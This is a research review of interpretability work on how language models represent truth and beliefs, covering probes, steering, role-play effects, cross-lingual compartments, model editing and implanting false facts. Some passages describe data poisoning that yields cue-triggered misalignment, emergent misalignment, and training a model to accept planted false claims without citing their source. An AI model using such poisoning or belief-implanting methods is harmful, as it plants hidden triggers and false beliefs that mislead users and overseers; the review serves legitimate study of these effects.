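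Even a real increase in confidence might not help a model solve a problem. We would expect it to affect decisions such as whether to attempt a problem and when to stop checking the answer. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that steering towards confidence after a model had proposed an answer could shorten the rest of its reasoning. On harder problems, steering too early reduced accuracy, apparently because the model stopped reconsidering important steps. Waiting until it had written 5,000 tokens avoided most of the loss but shortened the reasoning less. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), funded by Google DeepMind, also argues that confidence guides what models do. The results of Sanyal and colleagues therefore provide evidence that their intervention did not improve problem-solving,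 but little evidence about whether models use confidence at all.

### When successful steering misleads

Steering can also look like stronger evidence than it is. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), adding a truth direction switched the model's true-or-false label in almost all cases for every model family except Qwen. The direction may have changed the model's verdict on the statement, or it may only have made the word "True" or "False" more likely.

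Further questions can separate these possibilities. Suppose a prompt states that sound cannot travel through a vacuum, and we steer the model towards "false" as it reads the statement. The expected answers are:

| Effect of steering | Is it true that sound cannot travel through a vacuum? | Can sound travel through a vacuum? | Can astronauts in open space hear each other shout without radios? |
|---|---|---|---|
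| No effect | Yes | No | No |
| Changes the verdict on the claim | No | Yes | Yes |
| Favours the word "No" | No | No | No |
| Disrupts the model generally | Less certain | Less certain | Less certain |

A changed verdict and a preference for the word "No" produce the same answer to the first question, but the other two questions can distinguish them.

Comparing steering with a random direction helps to show whether an effect is just general disruption. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards a pattern associated with questions the models could not answer. Among wrong answers that the models had given inconsistently, this increased "I don't know" replies by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, compared with 7, 9 and 1 for a random direction with the same side effect, so the pattern had an effect of its own. But among wrong answers for which the model had produced the right answer in another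 sample, steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3%, compared with 6%, 6% and 9% for the random direction. There were only 33 to 71 such questions per model. Sadeghi and Becker think the right and wrong answers were nearly tied, so almost any push could change the model's answer.

The model's reasoning can also reveal whether steering did more than change one belief. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) steered models towards wrong answers and classified the reasoning that accompanied them. Some of it was confabulated, and some did not support the answer the model then gave. If steering had only changed the model's belief about one fact, we would expect the reasoning to lead from the new belief to the new answer. Hallucinations also became relatively more common as the steering grew stronger, which suggests that strong steering damages reasoning as well as redirecting it.

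Steering can also push activations to values they rarely or never reach in ordinary use. The answer may then change because later layers respond to an unusual input, even if the same direction normally has little effect on them. Replacing the activation with one from a real prompt in which the claim is false keeps the values closer to normal. Ablation, which removes the encoding, is a useful second check. If the answer stays the same and later components have not compensated, steering probably created an influence that the encoding does not normally have.

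## Repeating the test across conversations and adopted characters

The invented model gives "Sound cannot travel through a vacuum" a probability of 0.95 when asked directly and 0.20 after a long role-play. To find out whether its internal encoding of the claim also changed, we need to use the same probe, layer, token position and wording of the claim in both settings, and change only the text before the claim.

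Any earlier text might move a reading, so an empty prompt is not enough of a comparison. Suppose that in the role-play the model's character is on a spaceship and describes hearing distant explosions, and that the layer-24 probe gives these results:

| Text before the claim | Probe at layer 24 (invented) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.92 |
| Unrelated conversation of the same length | 0.80 |
| Story in which explosions in space are audible | 0.76 |
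| The role-play, replayed from a transcript | 0.25 |

The reading falls by 0.67 between the first row and the last, but an unrelated conversation lowers it by 0.12. The story lowers it only slightly more than the unrelated conversation does, so reading about audible explosions has little effect by itself. Replaying a transcript keeps the words identical on every run. If a live role-play has the same effect as the replay, it does not matter whether the model wrote its own lines. Experiments that use instructions benefit from a neutral one as an extra comparison. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) includes one alongside truthful and deceptive instructions.

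The probe also needs checking, since a probe trained in one kind of context may measure something else in another. Ying and colleagues found that a probe trained on statements from a model told to play a dishonest person had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary kinds of truth. Their probe trained on all the contexts together did not have this problem.

### How far irrelevant text moves a reading

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested Llama 2 and OLMo models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. They took probe readings of a hypothesis, such as that New York's shortest period of daylight is in December, with and without premises that support it, such as that New York is in the northern hemisphere. They then replaced the premises with unrelated ones or with random characters and calculated

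error = |reading after irrelevant text − reading alone| / |reading after the real premise − reading alone|.

If the real premise raises a reading from 0.50 to 0.80 and random characters lower it to 0.35, the error is the ratio of the two shifts, 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5. For Llama-2-7B on school science questions, a logistic probe trained without premises had an average error of 1.04 for random characters and 0.90 for unrelated premises. Meaningless text moved the readings about as much as relevant text did, even though the probe was 93% accurate. Training the probe on examples with premises reduced the errors to 0.52 and 0.58.

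The formula ignores the direction of each change, so the changes may largely cancel out across many claims. One reading after one role-play is weak evidence because the change in a single claim does not cancel out.

The direction that best separates true from false can also change with context. In four models, *How Context Shapes Truth* compared each statement's truth direction with and without a supporting or opposing passage. The two directions were almost at right angles in early layers and closest in the middle layers, but never the same. Passages that contradicted what a model had learned changed the direction more than passages that agreed with it. The comparison used ordinary angles, which can exaggerate differences between probes.

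In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) studied whether models' verdicts on known facts stay the same when what else counts as true changes, which they call perturbation stability. They asked 16 open models about true statements, with and without 100 other statements in the prompt. Some of the added statements used invented names ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates"), and others came from familiar fiction, such as the claim that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean.

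Without the extra statements, the models accepted about 61% of the true statements about cities. They stopped accepting 59% of those when the prompt included the invented names and 43% when it included the fiction. But there was no control text of the same length, so we do not know how much of the change was due to the content rather than the added length. Some answers also changed from wrong to right.

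In a parallel test, Dies and colleagues retrained a probe with the invented statements labelled as true. Depending on the subject, up to 32.7% of the true statements were accepted by the original probe but rejected by the new one, compared with at most 4.1% when the researchers labelled the fiction as true. The result suggests that models represent unfamiliar statements much like true ones. It does not show that a context changed any representation, because only the labels changed and the models' activations stayed the same.

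### Conversations that reverse the readings

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found a much more systematic change. They tested the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on two kinds of yes-or-no questions. General questions covered basic science, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. Topic questions, such as whether the model has conscious experiences, were about the subject of a particular conversation.

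They added each question to the end of a conversation twice, once with "Yes" as the model's reply and once with "No", and recorded the activations at that word. A logistic probe, trained on 90% of the general questions, scored how factual each answer looked. They summarised the results with a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(question, factual answer) − φ(question, non-factual answer)],

where φ is the probe's raw score and the sum runs over all the questions in a set. If the factual answer to a question scores 2 and the other answer −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If a conversation changes the scores to −1.5 and 1, it adds −2.5. A context that raises or lowers both scores equally leaves the margin unchanged.

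The first version of the probe failed when a user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model answered two sample questions wrongly. After this exchange, the margin for science questions outside the training set became negative. The probe may have learned to detect the answer expected in the conversation, which is normally the factual one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the general questions to the training data, still labelled by the real facts, so that the new probe had to mark factual answers in both ordinary and opposite-day conversations.

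They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. One was about the model's consciousness. In the other, the model's character explained the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same in both, but the margin for topic questions became negative. Gemma's own accuracy changed in a similar way:

| Questions | No context | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
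|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The chakra results are easier to interpret than those on machine consciousness, where people disagree about which answers are factual. The reversal was fairly stable across the layers where the probe could reliably classify general facts, so later layers do not seem to correct it.

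Several follow-up experiments narrow down the cause. When the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, the readings reversed much as they had in the replay. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker. Stories had much less effect. The readings hardly moved after Gemma's supposed reply contained a story about a civilisation inside the sun, and moved only somewhat more when the story was about a conscious model named Gemma.

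Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the readings follow the role the model is playing rather than changes in its knowledge or beliefs. The switching in the argument supports this conclusion, since nothing the model learned between turns would explain a change in belief each time.

The improved probe may still be tracking what the current speaker sincerely believes rather than what is true. Someone playing opposite day says false things but still holds the ordinary view, whereas the character in the chakra conversation apparently means what it says. A probe that tracked sincere belief would pass the opposite-day check but reverse in the chakra conversation. It would also follow the two speakers in the argument and barely react to a story. Training the probe on characters who sincerely hold false views about general facts could separate sincere belief from truth. *Do Linear Probes Generalize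 Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) starts from the related hypothesis that probes aimed at a model's persona will transfer better between contexts.

The study used few conversations, and the effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion one. The readings were taken after the answer, so they cannot show what produced it. In a separate experiment, the researchers steered Gemma before it answered, along a direction that normally makes "Yes" more likely. After the chakra conversation, the same steering made "No" more likely, but after the consciousness conversation it mostly worked as usual.

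### Characters that change answers more than readings

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found much smaller changes when Llama 3.3 70B played 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and a generic Athenian chronicler. For each character, the researchers wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and 120 false statements, matched by topic, that the character would have rejected. Both sets are false, so any difference in results between them should come from the character's views.

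They trained their probes on plain true and false statements from Marks and Tegmark, without any conversation, and took readings at the end of each statement, which they placed in the user's turn. They then rescaled the scores:

rescaled score = (score − average for false) / (average for true − average for false).

A typical false statement therefore scores 0 and a typical true one scores 1.

A prompt describing the character was enough to make Llama identify itself as that character every time. With this prompt, the raw score of the character's beliefs at layer 56 rose by 0.86 relative to the matched falsehoods, and the difference was positive for all 15 characters. But the two sets still scored close together, and the character's beliefs did not move into the range of true statements.

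Irrelevant text can cause part of such a change. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, 32 questions and answers about a character's life raised the readings for that character's beliefs by 1.18 relative to the matched falsehoods. Biographical facts about other characters changed the difference by −0.27, and two sets of encyclopedia-style facts changed it by −0.16 and −2.24. The second encyclopedia set thus had a larger effect than the relevant biography, in the opposite direction.

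Sturgeon and colleagues also changed the model's weights in three ways. They fine-tuned it on 300 answers written in character. They used Open Character Training, a longer procedure that starts from a written description of the character's worldview and also trains the model on reflections in the character's voice. And they trained a model on bad medical advice to produce *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of harmful data leads to harmful or deceptive behaviour on unrelated subjects.

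For the behavioural tests, researchers wrote a false claim into the model's reply and challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked a question whose answer depends on the claim.

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
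| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The model fine-tuned on 300 answers often withdrew the claim while still speaking as the character, which fits the small change in its readings. It also defended 65% of the claims that both the character and modern science accept, so it was not simply giving way whenever someone objected.

The +0.28 shift for emergent misalignment is not directly comparable with the other two shifts, because it is for statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse people responsible for them, while the others are for outdated beliefs. Readings for neutral statements stayed near zero in the misaligned model. The size of the shift also depends on the layer. For Open Character Training, the rise relative to matched falsehoods was 0.12 at layer 30 but 0.20 at layer 56, the layer used for emergent misalignment.

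The amount of training does not seem to explain the difference. Characters trained with the same method and number of examples as the misaligned models still showed smaller shifts. Retraining the probes does not explain it either. Emergent misalignment changed the truth direction much more than fine-tuning on a character did (the cosine with the original direction was about 0.58 for misalignment and 0.97 for characters), but the original probe found an equal or larger shift in the misaligned models.

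The more recent *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) complicates the idea that misaligned models have come to represent falsehoods as true. The study trained Qwen3.6-27B to state false outcomes of 12 recent news events, one event per model. All the models then stated the false outcome, but those whose probe readings still most strongly favoured the true outcome gave the most misaligned answers to unrelated questions, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. When the training text instead described a coherent world in which the false outcome happened, the model usually represented it as true and, for 11 of the 12 events, was less misaligned.

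Villegas-Suarez and colleagues took readings on the claim that each model had learned to assert, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues trained on medical advice and found the largest shifts in statements about history. A model could keep representing the medical advice as false while its readings on other subjects change. Taking readings from one model on both the claims it was trained to assert and unrelated subjects would show whether this happens.

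### Whether the two role-play results conflict

In Gemma, a conversation reversed the truth readings. In Llama, a character prompt left false beliefs looking false. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | Gemma conversations | Llama characters |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on | General questions, with and without opposite day | Plain statements outside any conversation |
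| Position of the reading | "Yes" or "No" in the model's reply | End of a statement in the user's turn |
| Claims | The subject of the conversation | Beliefs typical of the character's era |
| Context | Several turns arguing for a view | A description of the character, or facts about them |

The position of the statements is the most obvious possible explanation, because a reading from the model's own reply could reflect what its character would say. However, Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results changed little when they placed the statements in the model's turn.

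The probes are harder to rule out as an explanation. In Llama, the probe trained on plain statements still separated true from false in chat format at layer 56, with an AUROC of 0.92, but it was at chance in layers 24 to 30, which is a reason to trust the results from layer 56 more than those from layer 30. A separate probe distinguished the characters' beliefs from the matched falsehoods with 95.2% accuracy, along a direction almost at right angles to the truth direction. The truth probe scored the two sets about equally, so it was not simply detecting which claims the character would endorse. Lampinen and colleagues did not run a comparable check on their probe.

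The results agree on claims that had not come up in conversation. Gemma's readings for general facts stayed roughly the same even while its character claimed to be a god, and Llama's prompts did not argue for the beliefs being tested. Reversing a reading may require a conversation about the claim, not just a character who would accept it. Researchers could test this by having Llama discuss the aether as Darwin for several turns, then taking readings on the aether and on an outdated belief that had not come up. Using both kinds of probe on the same activations would show how much of the difference comes from the probes.

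Until someone runs such an experiment, the two results are compatible. We should not conclude from the Llama study that role-play never changes a model's truth readings, or from the Gemma study that adopting a character changes them in general.

### Whether a stable cue triggers the shift

A fragment should become active in situations we can identify in advance. The scripted argument meets this condition well because the researchers knew whose turn it was before each reading, and the readings changed direction repeatedly. Random variation or a gradual change of mind would not produce this pattern.

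The chakra conversation gave a less clear result. The researchers added a final exchange in which the user asked for a review of the conversation and the model criticised its earlier replies. The readings moved back towards the factual answers, but the margin did not become positive again. Either the switch to a critical role was incomplete, or the earlier turns were still affecting the readings.

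Training can also create a cue. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, such as what to do when bored on a road trip. When the question mentioned a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, 20% of the training data was insecure code. Asking for answers formatted as a Python string raised the misalignment rate from below 0.4% to 22.3%.

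The researchers chose these cues from the training data and tried them on new questions, so they did not have to invent one to fit each answer. Dubiński and colleagues call the result "conditional personas". But most answers remained normal even with the cue. The study also did not use truth probes, so we do not know whether the cue changes how the model represents facts.

The +0.28 shift in Llama differs because it is measured between two sets of weights and needs no cue in the prompt. By itself, it looks more like a general change of view than a second fragment. The case for a fragment would be stronger if the readings shifted only in prompts that resembled the medical training data.

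### Whether the new readings guide further inference

Gemma's 0% accuracy after the chakra conversation means that all its answers to the chakra questions switched to the character's view, which is some evidence of a consistent set of beliefs. However, the questions were closely tied to the conversation, so the model could have answered many of them by repeating claims already in the prompt. Accuracy on questions about the model's identity also fell, from 90.0% to 63.3%, which suggests that the change spread to some related matters. The results on consciousness were more mixed, since over a third of the answers still matched the original factual labels.

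Direct evidence shows that one truth reading can affect another within a prompt. When Schouten and colleagues shifted the activations for a premise towards "false" in Llama-2-13B, the readings for conclusions that followed from it fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the readings for conclusions it contradicted rose. Nobody has reported the same test on readings that a role-play had reversed. Such a test would show whether the model uses those readings in inference or whether they only accompany its answers.

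The misaligned Llama reasoned from false claims 82% of the time, far more often than the model fine-tuned on a character's answers. But the test scored each claim separately, so a model could pass it without having a consistent view. Graham and colleagues found contradictions in a model trained on insecure code, which is a reason to check for consistency.

For the invented model, we could replay the spaceship role-play and ask questions the script does not cover, such as whether someone outside the ship could hear its alarm, or whether a bell could be heard in an airless jar. We would take a probe reading on each claim, repeat the questions after the unrelated conversation, and then end the role-play and ask again. If the answers and readings change together during the role-play and return to normal afterwards, the model has something like a fragment, though we still wouldn't know whether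 the belief, if it is one, belongs to the instance or to the character. If only the claim about explosions changes, the model has probably just picked up a line from the script.

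## Checking whether training has stored knowledge in separate compartments

Role-play tests can show that a model has a fragment. A compartment is a fragment that the model also stores or updates separately, so to find one we have to look at what happens when training changes the weights.

The invented model gives "Sound cannot travel through a vacuum" a probability of 0.95 in English and 0.60 in another language. If it learned physics separately in each language, facts that appeared only in its English training text should be hard for it to use in the other language. And if we train it on English text that contradicts the claim, until the English probability drops to 0.10, the probability in the other language should stay near 0.60.

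Both results have other possible explanations. A model might have a single copy of a fact but fail to access it when the question is in another language. The English training might also leave a shared copy unchanged and only teach the model a new response to English questions. The second result is still the better evidence of separate storage, because it shows that the answers in the two languages can change independently.

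### One text in several vocabularies

In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) built an artificial case in which a model could easily share knowledge between versions of a vocabulary if it learned that they correspond. They gave each token several ID numbers, one per version. If "apple" is token 500 in the first version of a 16,384-token vocabulary, it is token 16,884 in the second. Texts in the two versions have the same grammar and facts but no ID numbers in common. Howe and Wingate then trained models with 1.1 million to about 1 billion parameters on English web text, split evenly among up to eight versions.

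They measured shared learning by the

slowdown = training steps needed with *c* versions / training steps needed with one version,

where both models have to reach the same *loss*. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, with *p* for the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If practice in one version did nothing for the others, each version would benefit from only 1/*c* of the text and the slowdown would be about *c*, or more if the model ran out of room. With perfect sharing it would be 1. A model with 41.9 million parameters and eight versions had a slowdown of 5.0 at one level of loss, so practice in one version helped with the others, but not much.

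The models also ended up worse. In a model with 14.7 million parameters, two versions raised the final loss by 0.15 and four raised it by 0.31, which means the typical probability the model gave the right token fell by 14% and 27%. A control experiment suggests that the versions were competing for the model's capacity. When the second version contained random tokens instead of language, the model learned English as efficiently as it did without a second version.

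A shared solution existed, but ordinary training from a random start did not reach it. When Howe and Wingate gave each word the same starting vector in every version and let the vectors drift apart during training, the slowdown disappeared. They could also train a model on one version, copy its vocabulary, and restore its performance with about 2% more training.

Howe and Wingate's most surprising result came from adding training examples that presented the same text in two versions, one after the other. The models learned to translate almost perfectly, but with few versions this did not reduce the loss on ordinary text. In the 14.7-million-parameter model, translation examples helped only once there were eight versions. Stronger weight decay, a setting that pushes weights towards zero during training, lowered this threshold to six when three quarters of the data was translations. In the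 1-billion-parameter model with eight versions, translations had to make up about half of the data before the extra loss fell from around 0.4 to around 0.2.

Another remedy trained the model directly to produce similar activations for the same text in different versions. It removed none of the extra loss with two versions, 26% with four and about 83% with six or eight. Howe and Wingate do not know why the remedies work better with more versions. The translation results mean we cannot infer that a model has a single store of knowledge just because it can translate between two forms.

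These experiments nearly satisfy the test of separate updating, since training on one version changed the weights but barely improved performance on the others. However, the versions had no surface features in common, while real languages share names, numbers and some words. Howe and Wingate therefore also trained models with 87 to 620 million parameters on English and Chinese Wikipedia. An ordinary shared vocabulary was only slightly better than two completely separate ones, so the models shared little between the languages. These models were small and early in training, and Howe and Wingate make no claim about larger ones.

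Poor performance in one format can also have a cause other than separate storage. Howe and Wingate trained a small model on facts about 15,000 invented people, written as biographies and as questions with answers. When trained only on the biographies, the model could complete 83.8% of the biographical facts. Adding the questions reduced this to 51.5% if the two formats had separate vocabularies and to 18.8% if they shared one, while accuracy on the questions stayed near 100%. If separate storage had caused the drop, the score should have been lower with separate vocabularies than with a shared one. The formats were apparently competing for the same limited capacity.

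### Facts that work in one direction

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues described the *reversal curse*, in which a model that learns "Alice's husband is Bob" in training may be unable to say who Bob's wife is. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the answer to the reversed question has to follow from the original fact. Swapping the two terms does not always ensure this, since "A whale is a mammal" does not imply that a mammal is a whale.

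*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes models' failures on reversed questions to the order of the words in training, not to a misunderstanding of inverse relations. It reports that models trained on both orders answer forward and reversed questions about equally well. Changing the training data can also reduce these failures without eliminating them. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a 1-billion-parameter model's success on reversed questions from near zero to 50%.

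The reversal curse could mean that the model has one record of the fact, which it can find from "Alice" but not from "Bob". There would then be no second copy to update. Calderon and colleagues' results for much larger models fit this explanation, since reversed questions were no harder when the models could choose the answer from a list.

A model that has overcome the reversal curse might store a fact once and retrieve it from either end, or store it twice, once for each direction. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked for signs of each. They trained Gemma-3 4B on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey through Time'", each preceded by a copy with some words blanked out. Its accuracy on reversed questions about invented celebrities rose from near zero to 45.0%. Accuracy stayed at 0% if the training never blanked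 out the name that the reversed question asks for, so the model had to practise producing names from descriptions.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the model's activations just before it answered in each direction. The activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear classifier could not tell whether a step between activations led from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. They conclude that the model probably stores the two directions as separate entries. This is only moderate evidence, because the model was about to name a film in one case and a person in the other, so its activations would differ even if both answers came from one entry. A better test would be to train the model on sentences saying that someone else directed the film, worded in one direction only, and then ask about it in the other direction.

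### Facts that do not cross between languages

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, controlled what a model could learn in each language. They took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and trained it further on Persian text from which they had removed 500 chosen facts. In the strictest version, they deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of a fact, such as Albert Einstein. The model then had to pick the right ending for a Persian sentence from five plausible options.

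Most facts the model had learned in English did not carry over. Those about Iranian and other Persian-related subjects, which are rare in English text, hardly transferred. The model did much better when the wrong options were random, because it could use clues such as a Persian-sounding name. The strictest deletion also removed the Persian spellings of the subjects' names, so the model may sometimes have failed to recognise who the sentence was about. The study is good evidence that facts can be unavailable outside the language in which they were learned, at least in a small model, but it does not show whether the model would keep two copies of a fact it learned in both languages.

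Large models have a similar gap. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, the newest of which was Grok 4.1 Fast from late 2025. Some questions were about facts with a Wikipedia article in only one of the tested languages. When these questions were asked in other languages, accuracy rose by 15 percentage points if the models could first consider where the fact came from and then reason in a language of their choice. Accuracy rose by only 6 points if they reasoned in the language of the question.

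The method also helped with facts that Wikipedia covers in every language tested. For questions in Japanese, accuracy was 39.3% when the models answered directly, 52.6% when they reasoned in Japanese and 66.8% when they chose which language to reason in. The weights did not change, so the models must already have stored many of the facts they had failed to give in Japanese, which is clear evidence of missing access. The results don't show whether the models have one store that they search poorly when asked in Japanese, or several stores that they reach by changing language.

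Consistent answers also don't show whether a model has stored a fact once or in separate copies. *Skill Issue* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that when a model gives the same fact in two languages, it has often stored the fact twice. To find out, we have to change the fact in one language and check whether the answer changes in the other.

### Correcting a fact in English only

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, did this with *model editing*, which changes a fact by calculating a small adjustment to the weights of a few layers. They edited facts in Llama-3.1-8B using English and then counted how often the new answer was more probable than the old one in five languages. With an editing method called AlphaEdit, on one set of facts, the results were:

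| Language of the question | New answer more probable than the old one |
|---|---|
| English (edited) | 97.0% |
| German | 89.6% |
| Hindi | 58.7% |
| Chinese | 57.9% |
| Urdu | 54.1% |

The figures for the last three languages may even overstate how far the edit carried over. If the model had not learned the original fact in Hindi, it may already have ranked the new answer higher before the edit.

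The mathematics of a simpler method, ROME, helps explain the failures. ROME treats a feed-forward network as a table that turns a pattern for the subject, *k*, into information about it. An edit adds a vector *r* to the output when the English pattern *k*₁ comes in. When the same subject in another language produces the pattern *k*₂, the edit adds α*r*, where

α = (*k*₁ᵀ *C*⁻¹ *k*₂) / (*k*₁ᵀ *C*⁻¹ *k*₁)

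and *C* summarises the patterns that the network usually receives. If the two patterns are identical, α is 1 and the whole edit carries over. At layer 20, α averaged 0.21 for German, 0.09 for Chinese, 0.03 for Hindi and 0.02 for Urdu.

Verma and colleagues found another obstacle besides the weak signal. They calculated the change that a direct edit in each language would have required, and it pointed in a largely different direction from the English one. When they trained the model to give the same subject similar patterns in different languages, α for Hindi rose from 0.03 to 0.62, but the share of successful edits rose only from 49.6% to 50.2%. For German, α rose to 0.86 and the share of successful edits fell from 72.6% to 61.2%.

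Judged by the model's answers, this result satisfies the test of separate updating for distant languages, because the English answer changed and the Hindi one often did not. It is weaker evidence that the model stores two copies of the fact. Verma and colleagues note that the layer where an edit takes effect need not be where the model stores the fact, and that their findings do not rule out shared representations. The edit may override the original fact in English without removing it, leaving it in place for every other language.

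### Implanting a false fact through documents

*Synthetic document fine-tuning* is a broader way to change what a model says about a fact. It trains the model on many generated documents that treat a chosen claim as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each claim, they described a world in which it is true, then generated 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

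They compared the results with those of two other methods. One was AlphaEdit, and the other was a system prompt that argued for the claim, the most convincing of 20 that they had another model write. They call the quality they were measuring *belief depth*, and assess it in three ways:

- **Generality:** whether the model uses the claim in related tasks. A model trained to think that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
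- **Robustness:** whether it keeps to the claim when told that its training included something false, when asked to find the error in a text that supports the claim, or when another model argues against it for four turns.
- **Internal representation:** whether truth probes classify the claim as true.

AlphaEdit did poorly on all three measures. The system prompts made the model use the claims widely, but it often gave them up under pressure. Only training on the documents usually did well on every measure. Variety in the documents was important for getting the model to generalize. When Slocum and colleagues instead trained on paraphrases of a single description, the model answered direct questions about as well but was less likely to use the claim in indirect reasoning.

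The exceptions were mostly what the researchers call egregious claims, which conflict with basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model was more likely to abandon these when challenged. Implanting worked better for false claims to which the original model had assigned a higher probability.

Ordinary truth probes classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. A stricter test used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 implanted falsehoods, 20 implanted truths and 20 facts that the researchers had left alone. They trained probes on 59 of these 60 topics and tested them on the remaining one. These probes could pick out most of the implanted falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones, which were about recent events. This does not show that the model disbelieved the falsehoods the probes picked out, because the probes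 seemed to rely partly on how normal a statement was, and the generated documents contained unusually many words for surprise.

The documents used to implant the false claims were all in English, yet the model gave answers consistent with those claims about as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English. This counts against the idea that a large model must store facts in a separate compartment for each language. It also suggests that the poor transfer in Verma and colleagues' experiment came partly from the editing method, though they used a much smaller model and tested mostly different languages.

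### Treating a fact in the prompt as known

Synthetic document fine-tuning needs a new round of training for every claim. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model that would accept any claim placed between special tags in its system prompt. They generated documents for thousands of false claims and put each claim, in its tags, before its documents. They then tested Qwen3-8B on claims it had not seen in training.

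The *belief rate* is the share of responses that act on the claim without mentioning the tags or the prompt in either the answer or the written reasoning. On simple questions, it was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Between 100 and 10,000 claims, each tenfold increase added about 0.1.

Resistance to challenge was weaker. After a user objected twice, the trained model still asserted the claim in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Models trained on documents about a single claim kept asserting it more often. The belief rate may also overstate what larger models accept. A version of Qwen with 27 billion parameters was mostly following the tag as an instruction. It acted on the claims about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of the time did it do so without citing the prompt.

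Sutradhar and Roger also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for chosen behaviour, to stop it from mentioning the tags. This raised the belief rate further, and the share of claims that survived two objections rose to 55%. But they warn that the training rewarded the same thing that the belief rate measures. The model could earn the reward by learning not to mention a claim's source, without accepting the claim any more than before.

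They therefore looked for evidence in something they had not trained on. Using the Jacobian lens, they counted words such as "false" and "mistaken" among the top ten at each layer. Just after the tags, the count in the original model averaged 0.53 for false claims and 0.01 for true ones. After training on the documents, it averaged 0.01 for both. This suggests that the model was not internally rejecting the claims, though the lens would miss doubt expressed in other words. Before the reinforcement learning, the lens readings also did not predict which claims would survive a challenge.

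### Old and new versions of the same fact

Training a model on a new version of a fact does not necessarily erase the old one. When Slocum and colleagues asked a version of Qwen about baking, its reasoning described 350°F as common advice, and it then recommended 450°F. The old figure was still available, but the model treated it as other people's opinion. We would expect this from a single view that includes what others think, so it is not a sign of two compartments.

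The gravity claim is a better example of what may be two versions of a belief, each guiding behaviour. The model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Which version it used depended on a predictable cue, as we would expect with fragments. However, the model could also infer from the request to find a false statement that the text contained one. The result shows that the model accessed the versions selectively, but not that they can be updated separately, because both were in the same set of weights and the researchers did not try correcting one of them.

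Slocum and colleagues came closer to testing separate updating by training a model on conversations whose system prompt described the claim as false and instructed the model to pretend it was true. When they removed that prompt, the model did not accept the claim. Labelling the documents as false had much less effect, and the model still came to accept all but the egregious claims. The researchers suggest that the training changed a role-playing part of the model and left its ordinary views unchanged. But the prompt contained the false claim, so the model could play along without storing anything new about it. The experiment shows that training in one setting can leave answers in another unchanged, but not that the model stored two versions of the claim.

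The same problem affects the tagged claims. For a claim that the model has never seen, the new version is in the prompt, so the weights need only contain a general habit of accepting whatever is in the tags. Sutradhar and Roger also had to train for the separation. When they trained on documents alone, the model accepted 56% of the false claims even without the tags. Adding ordinary conversations and using a low learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, kept that figure at the original model's level. Training still had some effect outside the tags, where the lens detected about 0.3 words indicating falsity for ordinary false statements, compared with 1.7 in the original model.

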